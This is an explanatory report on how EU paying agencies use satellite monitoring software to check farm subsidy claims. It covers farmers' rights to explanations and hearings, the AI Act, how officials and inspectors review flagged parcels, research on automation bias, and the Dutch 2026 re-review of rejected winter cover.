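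### What explanation the farmer can demand

The second credit case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment firm told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice found that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would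 meet the requirement, and that the complexity of the system did not excuse the firm from giving an explanation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

This kind of explanation is easy to write for a satellite marker. An agency could tell a farmer that her field's index stayed around 0.14 all winter and that the green cover rule requires more than 0.2. She could reply that frost had killed her mustard and that its stems still covered the soil. If the letter said only that the parcel had failed the condition, she would not know what to dispute. Explaining a random forest's result takes more work, because the agency would have to find out which changes in the curve would have made enough of the decision trees classify the field as another crop.

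Agencies that buy their software may also face claims of trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that the organisation must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves a trade secret.

The European Union's main CAP regulation requires member states to keep raw AMS data for at least three years and to give farmers access to relevant data about the land they use. The stated purpose of that access is to help farmers submit accurate claims, but the data could also help them contest a refusal.

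### Reasons and a hearing

The right to this explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. If an official played a real part in the decision, or if the farm is a company, farmers have to rely on older duties of public authorities.

In *Sopropé* (2008), a case about a Portuguese shoe importer, the Court of Justice held that authorities applying EU law must let people give their views before making a decision that significantly harms their interests, even if the specific rules do not mention a hearing. In *Kamino* (2014), it added that a later objection can make up for a missing hearing only if the person can have the decision suspended in the meantime. A court has to annul the decision only if a hearing could have led to a different outcome. Both cases concerned companies, so these rights also protect the farms that the GDPR does not cover.

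In both cases, customs authorities were demanding money. When an agency instead refuses to pay a farmer, suspending the refusal does not put the money in her account, so a hearing before the decision is more valuable to her. An AMS warning can serve as that hearing if it describes the finding precisely enough for her to answer it.

Dutch law has a rule that closely fits satellite checks. If an authority intends to reject an application because data about the applicant differ from what the applicant supplied, it must generally ask for the applicant's view first, with exceptions for some financial decisions. It must also give sound reasons. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State applied this requirement to software that calculates nitrogen pollution for permits, many of them for livestock farms. It required authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations so that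 people could challenge the results. For an AMS, that would include the thresholds as well as the images.

German law allows authorities to skip the hearing when they issue decisions by automatic means, and to leave out written reasons for those decisions if the circumstances do not call for them. The principles from *Sopropé* still apply when German authorities carry out EU farm law.

### Does the AI Act cover farm payments?

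The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems listed in an annex. The list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether natural persons qualify for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This entry does not mention farm subsidies.

The verbs fit what a paying agency does. The largest CAP payment is called basic income support, and the EU treaties make a fair standard of living for farmers an aim of farm policy. A smallholder who would lose money without the payment needs it.

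But the Act's preamble explains the category by listing healthcare, social security, social and housing assistance, and help in cases such as illness, old age or unemployment. It describes the recipients as typically dependent and vulnerable. CAP payments depend mainly on hectares, so larger farms usually receive more, and companies can receive them too. The argument that CAP payments fall outside the category is therefore stronger, although less so for payments designed for small farms.

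Even if the category did include farm payments, some monitoring software might not be covered. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Software that sorts parcels for an official might qualify for this exemption, but software whose red result leads directly to a refusal would not. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Dutch crop classifier would count as AI because it learns from data. The green cover rule, with its fixed threshold of 0.2, might not count on its own, although it can cost a farmer just as much.

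For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that allows people to oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to trust it too much (automation bias), and disregard or reverse its results. Agencies would have to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties would apply even where an official makes the final decision, a situation Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to examine each case. An agency could comply by having officials monitor the system as a whole and step in when something looks wrong.

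### Where the digital omnibus stands

The EU has been amending both laws through packages known as the digital omnibus. The AI package is in force and postponed the duties for the high-risk uses in the annex from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The stated reason was that technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendments also clarified the scope of the grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. An AMS that has run since 2023 might therefore not have to meet Article 14 for years, even if the Act covers it.

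The GDPR part is not yet law. In 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the European Parliament would follow. The Commission's draft would change little for paying agencies because it still allows automated decisions that are authorised by law, with safeguards. It would matter more to banks and other businesses that automate contracts.

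### What the farm rules say about unresolved parcels

Under the European Commission's 2018 rule, agencies had to visit the field when other evidence was inconclusive. They also had to record the results for each parcel in a control report, which anyone reviewing the case later could consult.

The European Commission's 2022 rules for the compulsory system do not require a person to visit or otherwise review an unresolved ("yellow") parcel. If only a geotagged photo can prove a condition and the farmer sends none, the condition counts as not met. The rules do not specify how an agency should treat other parcels that are still yellow when payment is due. They exclude hectares that fail a condition from the performance report, which suggests that undecided hectares stay in. If so, agencies have some reason to pay for yellow parcels without checking further.

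Red parcels are not guaranteed a human check either. Farmers may send additional evidence, which implies that the agency has to consider it, but the rules don't specify who does so or how. The main CAP law requires administrative checks on every claim, but these can be automated comparisons between databases. Any duty to have a person examine a red parcel before refusing payment must therefore come from national rules or from the general law above.

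### Three kinds of review

An agency can point to human oversight if an official examines a result before the decision, reconsiders it when the farmer objects, or checks a sample. In the earlier example of 100,000 parcels, 4,750 of the 9,250 red parcels were compliant, and examining every red parcel before the decision would take about 1,540 hours. If the agency reviewed results only on request and farmers objected for one in ten of the wrongly rejected parcels, it would correct at most 475 errors. Checking a random sample of 400 red parcels would reveal about 205 errors, enough to show that about half of all red results were wrong, but the other 4,545 errors would remain unless the agency reopened the other cases.

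| | Review before a decision | Review on request | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The agency, for every refusal | The farmer | The agency or an auditor |
| What is its legal role? | It takes the decision outside Article 22 if the official can really change the result | It is a minimum safeguard where a law allows automated decisions | It helps to show that the agency is reducing errors, but leaves unsampled decisions automated |
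| Whom does it help? | Every farmer whose wrong result the official spots | Farmers who object | Mostly later claimants |
| What should one check? | Does the official see the curve, the image dates and the farmer's reply, and have time to read them? | Did the farmer get an explanation she could answer, and does a person reconsider the case? | Are there enough red parcels in the sample, and is the evidence better than the software's? |

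## What inspectors and case officers do with flagged parcels

In Estonia, Ireland and Finland, the farmer is usually the first person to look into a flagged parcel. The agency sends a message asking for an explanation, a photo or a corrected claim. When the farmer replies or the deadline passes, an official takes up the case, starting from the software's result and anything the farmer has sent.

### From the message to the visit

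Estonia automated its mowing checks before the AMS became compulsory. Its paying agency, PRIA, helped build SATIKAS, which used Sentinel images from May to October to check whether farmers had mown, according to NEREUS, a network of European regions that use space technology. EARSC, which represents remote-sensing companies, described automated detection as a replacement for inspectors' mowing checks that covered every registered grassland.

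If the software has found no sign of mowing on a meadow by July, when the season's first results reach the agency, the agency e-mails the farmer and asks for geotagged photos or a change to the claim (PRIA, 2026). The e-mail contains a code for a task in Iva, the agency's photo app. The task lists the parcel, the deadline, the number of photos and the conditions in question, and a map guides the farmer to the zone where the app will take pictures (PRIA, *Pindalapõhiste toetuste taotlejatele toob tänavune aasta kaasa uued lahendused*, 2023). A farmer without a suitable phone can forward the e-mail to someone else.

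A farmer who has not mown yet may still have time to do so and photograph the result. Otherwise, the farmer can change the claim without a penalty until 1 November. If the farmer does not answer, or the answer leaves the matter unclear, the agency orders a field inspection. Since 2023, a red result has no longer automatically reduced an Estonian payment.

The software makes its last calculations in October, and inspectors usually finish their rounds by the end of that month. If a meadow turns red in the final calculation, the agency has at most a few weeks for an e-mail, a photo and a visit.

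Ireland sends its queries in rounds, starting with buildings, farmyards and roads on claimed land. Farmers or their advisers had 14 days to answer the round that began on 24 June 2026, according to gov.ie's *Important opportunity to correct BISS applications without any penalty* (2026). BISS is the Irish name for basic income support. A later round, with answers due by 1 September, covered crops that differed from the claim and land without signs of farming, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS notifications begin issuing for land use queries* (2026). Hungary's State Treasury also checks for land that is not farmland and for parcels with mixed cover, and added many more conditions in the system's second year, according to Agrárszektor's *Mit látnak a műholdak?* (2024).

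In the first Irish round of 2023, the agriculture department (DAFM) contacted 4,737 farmers. Farmers had answered about 91% of the notifications by the deadline, according to Agriland's *DAFM* (2023), and those who had not replied risked a visit and a penalty. The first round of 2026 produced nearly 1,500 notifications, according to Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026). Much of the drop is probably because a farmer has to take a barn off the map only once.

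Ala-Siurua (2026), in *Viimeinen niittopäivä lähestyy*, reported that the Finnish Food Authority sent queries about mowing for some 23,300 farms and 92,000 parcels on 4 September, 11 days before the last day for mowing. The agency attributed the high number to long cloudy spells and to farmers who had not mown yet. It sent another 3,800 farms queries about 5,500 parcels where the satellite data did not show the grass the farmer had declared.

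| | Estonia, 2026 | Ireland, 2026 | Finland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the query arrives | E-mail with a photo task | Notification to the farmer or adviser | Message in a phone app |
| Time to answer | Deadline stated in each task | 14 days in the June round | 11 days to take the photo, 39 to send it |
| If the answer does not settle the case | Field inspection | Possible field visit | The parcel can count as over-claimed |

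The Finnish agency sends its queries before the mowing deadline, so they also serve as reminders, and many of the 92,000 parcels were neither breaches nor software errors when the message went out. A farmer who mows in the next 11 days and sends a photo loses a little time. The risk is to farmers who miss the message. Claims close to changes on 1 October, but farmers can answer queries until 13 October, so a farmer whose late photo fails to convince the official can apparently no longer withdraw the parcel.

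Agencies disagree most about yellow parcels. gov.ie's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* describes yellow as inconclusive and in need of further AMS processing, while an earlier version of the page defined it as a potential breach or an inconclusive result. For payment, Ireland treats yellow much like green because it considers both colours to give some confidence in the claim, so a yellow parcel can pass without anyone looking at it.

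Planet, a satellite company that sells monitoring software to paying agencies, describes a different arrangement, in which a red result lets the agency refuse the payment immediately and a yellow one needs human review. Officials would then miss mistakes in the results the software classifies with high confidence. The Estonian e-mail at least gives the owner of a red parcel a chance to reply before anyone cuts the payment.

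### Photos and desk reviews

A photo is useful only if it proves where and when the farmer took it and shows the condition in question. The Finnish agency wants to see that the farmer has mown or thoroughly grazed the entire parcel, which is hard to show from one corner of a large meadow. The agency accepts older photos if the farmer took them with its app.

Estonia is just as strict about the app. Photos that a farmer takes with an ordinary camera and sends by e-mail have no value as evidence, and the app cannot import pictures. These rules are meant to prevent fraud. Planet's software for the same purpose helps agencies detect whether someone has altered a photo, its location or its date, according to Planet's *Geotagged Photo Application*. The Finnish agency has asked the police to investigate suspected photo forgeries in satellite monitoring, according to *Vuoden 2025 valvontatulokset,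 laadunarviointi ja seuraamusjärjestelmä* (Roininen, Liiri and Heikkinen, 2026), presented at a training session for local authorities and advisers.

The strictness also excludes some honest farmers' evidence. Suppose a farmer mows on 10 June under cloud and photographs the bales with an ordinary phone. When the query arrives in September, the June picture doesn't count and a new one would show tall grass, so the simplest way to prove the first cut may be to mow again. Estonian farmers can prevent this by sending pictures through Iva without waiting for a task, but they have to guess which field the software will get wrong.

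Once the answers are in, officials work at a screen. Planet's *Applications* lists a tool in which experts review the markers and colours and record their own assessment. If half of the 92,000 Finnish mowing queries led to a photo and an official spent ten minutes on each photo, the agency would need about 7,700 hours, or about 55 people working full-time for a month.

Agencies therefore have a strong reason to automate this step too. Agrarmarkt Austria (2024), the Austrian paying agency, presented an approach that treats farmers' photos as equivalent to satellite data and analyses both with AI, and it expected a large number of photos. If software also analyses the photos, a farmer's answer may reach no official, even if she believes she is explaining her case to a person.

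Satellite checks do not always reduce office work, even when they save time in the field. ESPI, the European Space Policy Institute, reported that Slovenia's agency saves four to six hours per average field inspection, although it still needs better methods for parcels under half a hectare. The Czech Supreme Audit Office found that farm inspections had decreased but the paying agency's workload had not, and that its staff still do part of the work by hand, according to Agris.cz's *NKÚ* (2026). The AMS covered 94% of the area instead of the planned 100%. In 2025 the agency also signed a contract worth 36.2 million crowns for experts to assess commercial satellite images outside the AMS. The agriculture ministry disputed parts of the audit and said the benefits had only ever been expectations.

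### What the inspector does now

In *Pindalatoetusi hakatakse seirama pinnaseire abil* (2022), the Estonian agency PRIA said it expected inspectors' visits to sampled farms to almost disappear for area payments, except where other data could not settle a question. Inspectors in Estonia now mainly check conditions that satellites cannot monitor, and PRIA usually takes the parcel's area from the land register.

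Inspectors' work has become narrower but more exacting. An Estonian inspector may walk a boundary with a GPS device, measure hedges and islands of trees in a field, or sample hemp to test for THC. Hemp sampling runs from 20 days after flowering begins until 10 days after it ends. The farmer can add remarks to the inspection report, and signing it confirms that the inspection took place, not that the farmer agrees with the result. The farmer then has 15 calendar days to object in writing.

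Finland inspected 790 whole farms in 2025, about 2% of the total. It chose around 31% of them at random and the rest with a mathematical model that gave farms a higher chance of selection if, for example, their parcels had long boundaries for their area. Long, narrow parcels are also the hardest for the software to assess. Only the randomly chosen farms show how common problems are on ordinary farms, so finding a problem on a farm with such parcels does not by itself confirm that the model works, though an inspector may take it that way.

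Regional authorities also received about 1,500 parcels for field checks because aerial images did not clearly show farming. Inspectors who know that a parcel "does not look farmed" arrive more suspicious than they would be at a randomly sampled one, and they have to be open to finding a lightly grazed meadow.

A visit can show things that Sentinel images do not. The Czech ministry gave the width of a flower or grass strip as an example. Estonia's software detects a loss of plant mass but cannot tell mowing from grazing, while an inspector can see dung, fences and uneven grass. As an exception, Estonian rules allow weeds up to 20 centimetres tall on bare fallow if they have not flowered, which someone has to judge on the spot. An inspector can also lift the brown stems of a frost-killed cover crop and see that they still protect the soil.

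How much an inspector can establish on a visit depends on its timing. A barn on claimed land will still be there a year later. Cereal stubble is enough to identify the crop until the farmer ploughs it in. A meadow looks mown for only a few weeks, after which an inspector can only infer the cut from the age and height of the regrowth. Bales that a farmer failed to remove leave yellow patches, but an inspector can find no evidence on the ground that bales were removed on time. In Ireland, inspectors may take geotagged photos during a visit, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025* (2025). These preserve the evidence for anyone who reviews the case later.

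Visits also provide the best information about the software's mistakes. Few figures are public, but Finland has disclosed some results from its annual quality assessment. Error rates for 2025 were lower overall than the year before, but reached 9.26% for the scheme that pays for biodiversity plants, 3.77% for nature management grassland and 3.66% for catch crops. These figures don't separate wrong refusals from wrong payments. The agency's response focused more on the risk of paying too much. It will query more farmers who claim for biodiversity plants and choose a sample of them according to risk.

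Finland now does part of this assessment from satellite data and makes unannounced field visits when the data cannot confirm a result. Estonia still does most of it on the ground, although EU rules no longer require that.

An official who confirms a wrong result on one small field may set off several payment reductions at once, and the total loss can exceed the value of the parcel. In an example by Roininen and colleagues, a 2-hectare parcel turns out not to be farmland. The farm loses basic income support for 2 hectares, an environmental payment for 5 and a payment for grassland on peat soil for 6, although it had claimed only 3 hectares under that last scheme. Finnish satellite monitoring can also lead to such area differences.

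### Do people correct a machine's advice?

A case officer has to decide whether to contradict the software, and researchers have tested how well people do this in other settings. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) is an early study of the public sector. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

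The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904, all members of the public. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a poor prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no greater deference to the algorithm, and it found no ethnic pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers thought the scandal had made civil servants more alert.

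The participants did not trust the algorithm more than a human expert, but they may have trusted both too much. This result is often summarised as good news about human reviewers, although it does not rule out that problem.

Dutch police officers behaved similarly when they used a mock crime prediction system. In *'Just like I thought'*, a two-by-two experiment, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This habit can help officers with sound intuitions catch bad advice, but it also leads them to discard good advice they did not expect.

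That suggests the official's background matters in farm checks. Someone who has walked wet pastures for twenty years will have an opinion about whether cattle could have grazed one. A newly hired case officer who has only seen satellite curves will probably have no intuition to weigh against a score of 0.9.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a Joint Research Centre experiment on human oversight, in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the advice. A paying agency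 has a similar interest, because wrong payments cost it more than wrong refusals.

Training gives only partial protection against automation bias. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a chatbot. All had completed a course on using AI. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial was small, but the gap was large for people who knew the subject and the tool's weaknesses.

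The work involved in disagreeing also affects reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many offices also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. If an official can confirm a red parcel with one click but has to write a paragraph to release it, a wrong flag is easier to confirm than to correct.

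Officials may also miss errors because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for an object in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An official who checks thousands of yellow parcels, few of them breaches, faces a similar search. Officials checking red parcels could likewise miss false rejections, if there are few of them.

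*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced excessive reliance on wrong advice, though participants liked them least. A paying agency could apply this by showing the official the images, the weather and the farmer's photo first, and the colour only after the official has recorded a judgement.

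Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But when people outperformed the AI on a task, the combination beat both, and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. An official therefore helps most where she knows something the software does not, and she is unlikely to learn it by reviewing a curve with no further evidence.

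### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. In his view, because the policies seem to offer protection, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. They also let the agency and the vendor blame bad decisions on the official who was supposed to catch them.

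In his view, an agency should have to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, not just promise that someone will look at each case. The public should then have a chance to examine and approve that justification.

The argument applies well to farm payments. An agency could answer criticism of a high false rejection rate by pointing to officials who review red parcels, even if those officials see only the curve that led to the red result. A convincing account of the review would reduce the pressure to improve the threshold or the marker.

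Some evidence from real offices goes against this view. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They could also use details from the call and other records.

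*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles that a person may have in an automated decision besides catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating the affected person with respect or taking responsibility. A farmer who has lost a payment may value a conversation with someone who understands her land, even if the decision stands. But filling these roles does not in itself reduce the number of wrong refusals, so an agency that says human review makes its decisions more accurate needs evidence of that.

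In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that for oversight to work, overseers need the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. This partly answers Green, since it treats failure as something that better working conditions can fix. It also supports him, because many oversight rules guarantee none of these four things.

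Green's objection is strongest against a desk review in which the official sees only what the software has processed. It is much weaker when the official can obtain new evidence, as the Allegheny screeners could, and an inspector standing in a field has better evidence than they did.

### How far the experiments apply to a field

Most of the experiments placed people in unfamiliar situations for an hour or less and gave them a fixed set of information. Officials at a paying agency handle the same kinds of cases for years, can ask the farmer questions, and can send someone to inspect the parcel. They could well perform better than the participants, but only if they learn which of their past decisions were wrong. In the ordinary process, they find out that they wrongly confirmed a refusal only if the farmer objects.

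Farm checks also differ from the hiring and lending experiments in that a paying agency can find out whether a meadow flagged red had been mown, if someone gets there in time, whereas nobody can observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. This makes it unusually easy for agencies to test their reviewers, as Green wants governments to do.

An agency could measure, at modest cost, how many false rejections its desk review catches. Inspectors would visit a random sample of newly red parcels, and the agency would then put 200 that they found compliant into the officials' normal queue, unmarked. If officials released 150 of them, the agency would know that its desk review catches about 75% of false rejections, give or take six percentage points. Adding some confirmed breaches would show whether officials were releasing almost everything. In Estonia, inspectors already visit farms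 for the quality assessment, so the agency already pays part of the cost.

Inspectors would have to visit within weeks of the red result. For mowing, that means summer, when they are busiest. Evidence of winter cover lasts from autumn until the farmer works the soil in spring. If the agency refuses the payment after the evidence is gone, the official who hears the farmer's objection has to decide from images and any photos the farmer took.

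## The Dutch re-review of 2026

In the spring of 2026, when farmers were already sowing the next crop, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), the Dutch paying agency, told many of them that some of their environmental work in 2025 did not qualify for payment. In more than a thousand files, the software had rejected winter soil cover on parcels that no official had examined. Parliament asked for people to recheck the rejections, and the ministry's reports on the outcome contain some of the few public figures on the results of such reviews.

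### The first season of satellite checks on eco-schemes

Dutch farmers choose from 26 eco-activities. Each activity earns points for its contribution to environmental goals. It also has a value in euros per hectare, which Wageningen University calculated from its costs and the income a farmer gives up. A farm needs a minimum number of points and a minimum value to receive anything, and its total value then places it in bronze, silver or gold. Because the scheme pays for results, a farmer whose herb mixture fails to come up must take the activity out of the claim by 15 October, despite having done nothing wrong.

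In May 2025, farmers applied for just over €221 million from a budget of €152 million, according to *Herziening van het Gemeenschappelijk Landbouwbeleid* (2026), a letter the agriculture ministry (LVVN) sent to parliament on 12 May. By December, farmers had cut their claims by only about €7 million. By 1 June 2026, RVO had decided 98% of the claims and paid out €160 million, according to the ministry's letter of 5 June, *Kamerbrief Eco-regeling en gecombineerde opgave 2026* (2026). That leaves about €54 million unpaid, a quarter of what farmers were still claiming in December. A little of it belongs to the undecided claims. Most of the rest probably reflects activities that RVO rejected and the lower payments that followed, but the ministry did not break the sum down by activity.

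Agriculture minister Van Essen (2026) confirmed in *Antwoord van minister Van Essen*, a reply to questions from parliament, that RVO had used the satellite-based Area Monitoring System (AMS) for several eco-activities for the first time in 2025. His officials had noted a week earlier, in the Ministerie van LVVN's *Beslisnota beantwoording kamervragen BBB aan MLVVN* (2026), that the system led to more rejected parcels than in previous years. Van Essen considered the number of rejections in line with expectations because field samples had already shown breaches.

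The rise alone does not show whether the software was wrong. In 2023 and 2024, RVO checked a much smaller share of participants by sampling, so wider checks would have led to more rejections even if nothing had changed in the fields.

### Which red parcels an official examined

For most eco-activities, officials examined every red parcel before RVO rejected it, using aerial photos and other available material. For green cover (*Groenbedekking*), which requires a crop to cover at least 80% of the soil for a set period, officials examined only a sample of the red parcels, and RVO rejected the others based on the software's result.

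This activity was a poor choice for an exception. The scheme allows farmers to let frost kill a cover crop before the next crop, so a frost-killed crop still counts as cover, as Van Essen confirmed in April. But the Dutch green cover rule tests for living leaves, with an NDVI threshold of 0.2, so a field of frost-killed mustard can fail it.

If RVO applied that rule unchanged, it could also wrongly pass parcels. When living plants with an NDVI of 0.70 cover 30% of a parcel and the rest is bare soil at 0.13, the average is 0.30 and the parcel passes. An official with a sharp aerial photo could correct both kinds of error, but only the frozen mustard would be among the red parcels.

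The ministry does not appear to have published what officials found in the 2025 sample. That result would have been the best early sign of how many of the other rejections were wrong.

Members of parliament did not yet know about the sampling when they debated the eco-scheme on 23 April, 19 days before the letter that disclosed it. Van Essen told them that he trusted the system and that RVO sent its decisions "by means of a human act", according to the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Landbouw- en Visserijraad d.d. 27 april 2026* (2026). His remark may have been literally true, since an official can send a decision without examining the parcel. But the examination is what matters to the farmer and under the data protection authorities' reading of "solely automated".

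### From the motion to 1,345 files

In early April, *Vragen van het lid Van der Plas* (Van der Plas, 2026) raised reports in parliament that RVO was rejecting activities with minimal reasons and sending its decisions too late. RVO had begun sending decisions after the final payment rates appeared on 10 March, and 94% of applicants had theirs by 13 April. Claims for 2026 were open from 1 March to 18 May, so farmers disputing their 2025 decisions had to commit to new eco-activities at the same time. In *Herbeoordeling eco-regelingen 2025 moet prioriteit krijgen*, the farmers' organisation LTO asked RVO to finish a re-review before the claims window closed.

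At the debate, the Christian Democrat Koorevaar proposed a motion that parliament later adopted in an amended form. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Koorevaar c.s* (Koorevaar, Lohman and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to consider how far RVO could reassess eco-scheme decisions that had led to substantial reductions, giving human judgement more weight. Bromet, of the green-left alliance, objected that the motion assumed that the checks were unreliable and that farmers would drop out, and suggested asking the government for the facts first. Koorevaar replied that the complaints came from farmers and from advisers of all kinds, including those who work with organic farms. He gave the example of green fallow, unharvested land under plant cover, which had not shown up well on satellite images.

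The ministry's order was narrower than the motion. The ministry told RVO to have officials assess all 1,345 files in which rejected green cover had led to a lower payment. It saw no reason to redo the other activities, including green fallow, because an official had already examined each red parcel and the results matched those of inspections on farms.

That decision treats an official's involvement as enough, whatever evidence the official had. In August, Van Essen wrote that RVO had adjusted its method for green fallow to take better account of mowing, mulching and drought, but he did not say when. If RVO made the change after the 2025 decisions, officials had confirmed those rejections using a method the agency later found deficient, and the farmers concerned could get another review only by objecting.

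### From 2% in June to 386 files in August

By early June, officials had re-reviewed about 60% of the roughly 3,700 parcels and approved the activity after all on about 44 of them (2%). Van Essen provisionally concluded that nothing pointed to structural errors in the AMS's assessments, and considered the motion dealt with.

LTO complained on 13 July that few re-reviews led to a reversal. A week later, Koorevaar (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Koorevaar*, cited the complaint and asked for the numbers. Van Essen (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over de beschikkingen voor de Eco-regeling*, replied on 28 August that RVO had finished all 1,345 files. RVO had also reassessed files in which rejecting green cover because of a frost-killed crop had affected the payment. In 386 cases the farmer received more money.

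| | 5 June 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the ministry counted | Parcels | Files |
| Reviewed | About 60% of some 3,700 | All 1,345, plus an unstated number of frost files |
| What counts as a change | The activity is approved after all | The farmer receives a higher payment |
| Result | About 2% | 386 |

The 386 cases are equal to 29% of the 1,345 original files. The true share is lower if RVO added files beyond those 1,345. It would be 21% with 500 extra files and 16% with 1,000. The 2% figure from June counts parcels, so comparing it with these percentages doesn't show that the error rate rose between June and August.

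Counting files instead of parcels explains only a small part of the gap. The 1,345 files contained nearly three parcels each on average, and one approved parcel can be enough to raise a farmer's payment. But 2% of 3,700 parcels is 74, so even if each belonged to a different file, they would account for only 74 of the 386 higher payments.

If all 386 came from the original files, officials must have approved at least 23% of the parcels still unfinished in early June, compared with 2% of those they had finished by then. This is possible if they left the difficult frost cases until last. Otherwise, many of the higher payments came from the added files, or officials became more willing to approve parcels.

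In May, the ministry described the 1,345 files as all those where rejected green cover had lowered the payment, and it did not explain how any frost files could fall outside them. In June, it described the 1,345 as rejections without prior human assessment. If the June description is right, the added frost files may be ones that officials had examined in the original sample and rejected. The May letter supports this reading, because RVO was also to check whether its human assessments had taken enough account of frost-killed crops. In that case, some of the 386 farmers received more money because RVO corrected an earlier human assessment.

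### Reviewer, evidence or criterion

The number of corrections alone does not show that human judgement is better than the software, because three things may have changed between the original decision and the re-review.

RVO officials reviewed the parcels that software alone had assessed, but nobody outside the agency appears to have checked their results. Field inspections could not settle the matter because farmers had already started the new season on the parcels.

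The evidence changed more, because officials could use aerial photos and other data alongside the satellite curves, and by August RVO was taking account of frost-sensitive crops and periods of frost. Frost can explain a sudden fall in NDVI after a cold December night on a parcel of mustard, which dies in a hard frost, but it is a less likely explanation on a parcel of winter rye, which usually survives. Ploughing would also make the curve fall, but an aerial photo taken afterwards could show whether stems still covered the soil.

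Software could use much of that evidence without a person. It could combine the declared crop with weather records and mark a parcel yellow when a frost-sensitive cover crop turns brown after a frost. If that would have caught most of the 386 cases, the re-review mainly revealed missing data. An official would still have to tell dead stems from bare soil, at least until a marker for dry vegetation can do it.

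The legal criterion did not change, because frost-killed cover had always counted. Most of the rejections in the 1,345 files came about because RVO could not establish that 80% of the soil had been covered throughout the period. The ministry held that it may not lawfully pay for an activity that nobody can demonstrate. Under this standard of proof, an official who finds the images inconclusive confirms the rejection.

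Officials had confirmed 98% of cases by June, but that does not mean they found bare soil in all of them. Some farmers may have had the required cover but no way to prove it.

In June, officials were already supposed to explicitly consider frost-killed crops, so the jump can't be explained by RVO discovering the frost problem late. Officials may have received better weather data, or accepted less proof for parcels where frost was likely. RVO could find out by recording a reason for each reversal, or by having officials assess the same parcels with and without the weather data. The published answers don't break down the reversals by reason.

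### Whether the error is structural

Van Essen repeated in August that the re-reviews gave no reason to think the AMS made structurally wrong assessments, although human assessment remained useful in specific situations such as weather damage.

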